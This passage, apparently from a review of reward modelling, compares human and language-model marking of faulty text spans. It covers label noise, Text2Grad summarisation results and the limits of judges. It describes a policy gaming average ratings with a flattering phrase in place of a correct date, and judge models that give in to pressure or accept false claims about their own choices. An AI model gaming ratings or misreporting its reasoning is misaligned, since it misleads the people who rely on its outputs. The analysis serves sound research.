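The reward model learned to find faults in code fairly well, but on open questions it missed nearly four-fifths of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Wang and colleagues argue that missing marks do less harm than wrong ones because missing marks only make the updates sparser. But on open questions, more than half of the reward model's negative rewards went to tokens that GPT-4o had not marked as poor.

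People accepted many more spans than these figures would suggest. Some of the extra spans probably contained real faults that GPT-4o had left out. However, the people checking them also judged whether the critique justified the span, and a persuasive critique can make almost any span look reasonable. Their approval shows that the marks are plausible, but it doesn't show that they would pass the test of changing the text.

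A reward model's accuracy may stay high even when the model has learned from poor judgements. Wu trained two reward models on preferences between whole answers after swapping a random share of the labels. With 10 percent swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It had halved by the point where 16 percent of labels were swapped for the smaller model, and 33 percent for the larger one.

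Random mistakes can bring two scores closer together without changing their order, so a smaller lead is not necessarily harmful. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest differences in score, the smaller model reversed 40 percent of its preferences, compared with 23 percent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. If people explain close decisions less accurately than easy ones, errors in their marks would also follow a pattern.

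With half the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about quality, and the model increasingly favoured longer answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest, out of as many as 64, was no better than choosing at random. The chosen answer's score still rose as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure, so a developer should not take this rise as a sign of progress.

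### People and language models as markers

If people's explanations are partly guesses, a language model might guess just as well. Kasner and colleagues compared human annotators with six language models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks. Both marked errors in translations, propaganda techniques in news articles, and errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports.

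On the texts written from data, the best models agreed with crowdworkers about as much as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The models did worse on propaganda, where the human annotators were experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.16 with the experts, compared with 0.31 among the experts themselves. Annotating a thousand texts cost about \$500 with crowdworkers and \$3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

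Kasner and colleagues then checked a sample of marks without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5 percent of 216 model marks completely correct. They also checked 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and judged 45.3 percent correct. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the model marks came from two tasks and the human marks from only one.

A mark counted as correct only if it had both the right location and the right error category. Of the 108 human marks, 49 were correct, 4 were partly correct, 17 had the wrong category, 31 were simply wrong, and the researchers could not decide about 7. If a mark with the wrong category still points to a real problem, about 65 percent of the human marks did so. That figure is more relevant for training that uses only a mark's location, though such training would still penalise text that had nothing wrong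 with it for 29 percent of the marks.

In this study, even the model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human marks by only 51 percent of their characters, or 24 percent if the category also had to match. So a developer who discarded every model mark that no person had made would lose many correct ones.

The *Text2Grad* experiments compare what happens when a policy trains on marks from different sources. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the measure was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of its wording, in the same order, a summary shares with one that a person wrote:

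| Training signal | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.195 |
| Labels on individual tokens throughout the text | 0.196 |
| One score per summary, with PPO | 0.262 |
| Spans from GPT-4o, without written reasoning first | 0.275 |
| Human feedback, converted to span rewards | 0.286 |
| Spans from GPT-4o, with written reasoning first | 0.291 |

Human feedback scored 0.005 lower than GPT-4o's, a difference too small to show which is better, especially since the comparison includes only one figure for each version and no spread over training runs. How the algorithm used the spans mattered much more. Giving full reward only to the nouns and verbs in a span lowered the score from 0.291 to 0.237, and giving more reward to the beginning of each span lowered it to 0.253. Both results are worse than using a single score per summary.

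More detailed labels did not help. When GPT-4o labelled tokens individually, it gave a label to about 70 percent of them, mostly verbs and function words, and the policy was no better than after supervised training. The spans covered only about 30 percent of the tokens. Leaving some text unmarked can apparently be better than labelling every word, because a judge who must label "the" or "was" has little to base the label on.

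These results show that both kinds of feedback are useful for writing summaries like the human ones. The comparison involved no human ratings, though, so it doesn't show whether either kind identified what caused a person's rating. It also doesn't cleanly compare how well people and GPT-4o choose spans, because the human feedback was converted to span rewards.

Today's models are stronger than those in either study and may find more of the real faults. But finding faults is different from explaining why a particular person gave a rating. A language model that marks an answer on that person's behalf is like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who could only infer what would plausibly have mattered. Its marks could match the person's own account and still miss the cause if both came from the same plausible theory.

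A language model used as the judge may also explain its choices inaccurately. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. With their written reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of trials. When the conversation contained only the choice, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. This was an extreme case, and six models still almost never accepted the claim. But when Wu pressed the models to change a choice, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. A judge model's later explanation may therefore depend on what someone has just told it.

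### When judges cannot find the errors

Some errors do not affect the rating because the judge does not know enough to notice them. A reader without medical training may give a high rating to a fluent answer containing a dangerous dose, and mark the friendly introduction as the best part. That mark could correctly identify what caused the rating. Changing the introduction would lower similar readers' ratings, while correcting the dose would hardly affect them. Testing these changes would confirm what caused the rating but would not reveal that the reader had missed the most important fact.

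Suppose a wrong date in a booking reply lowers the rating by four points when a judge notices it, but only one judge in ten does. The error then lowers the average rating by 0.4 points. If a warm closing phrase raises every judge's rating by half a point, the policy can gain more by adding the phrase than by getting the date right. Dividing the average rating correctly among the parts of the reply would only make the policy learn this faster.

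If 20 judges read the reply, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them marks the date, and one mark is enough for someone to check it against the customer's message. An average rating would hide what that judge noticed, and a majority vote would discard it. The mark is useful as a reason to investigate a possible fault, but a mark from one judge in 20 is very weak evidence of what moved the ratings.

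Judges can also find more errors if they have better evidence. The workers who marked long answers by type of error could consult the source passages, and the labellers of mathematical solutions could see the correct final answer. But Kasner and colleagues' crowdworkers had the data behind each text, and nearly three in ten of their sampled marks were still wrong.

Kasner and colleagues suggest that a language model could mark the text first and a person could then correct its marks. This might help the person notice errors they would have missed. It could also lead them to approve false marks, just as the workers in Wu's study justified choices they had not made. A developer could measure how often this happens by planting false marks among the suggestions and counting how many the person removes.
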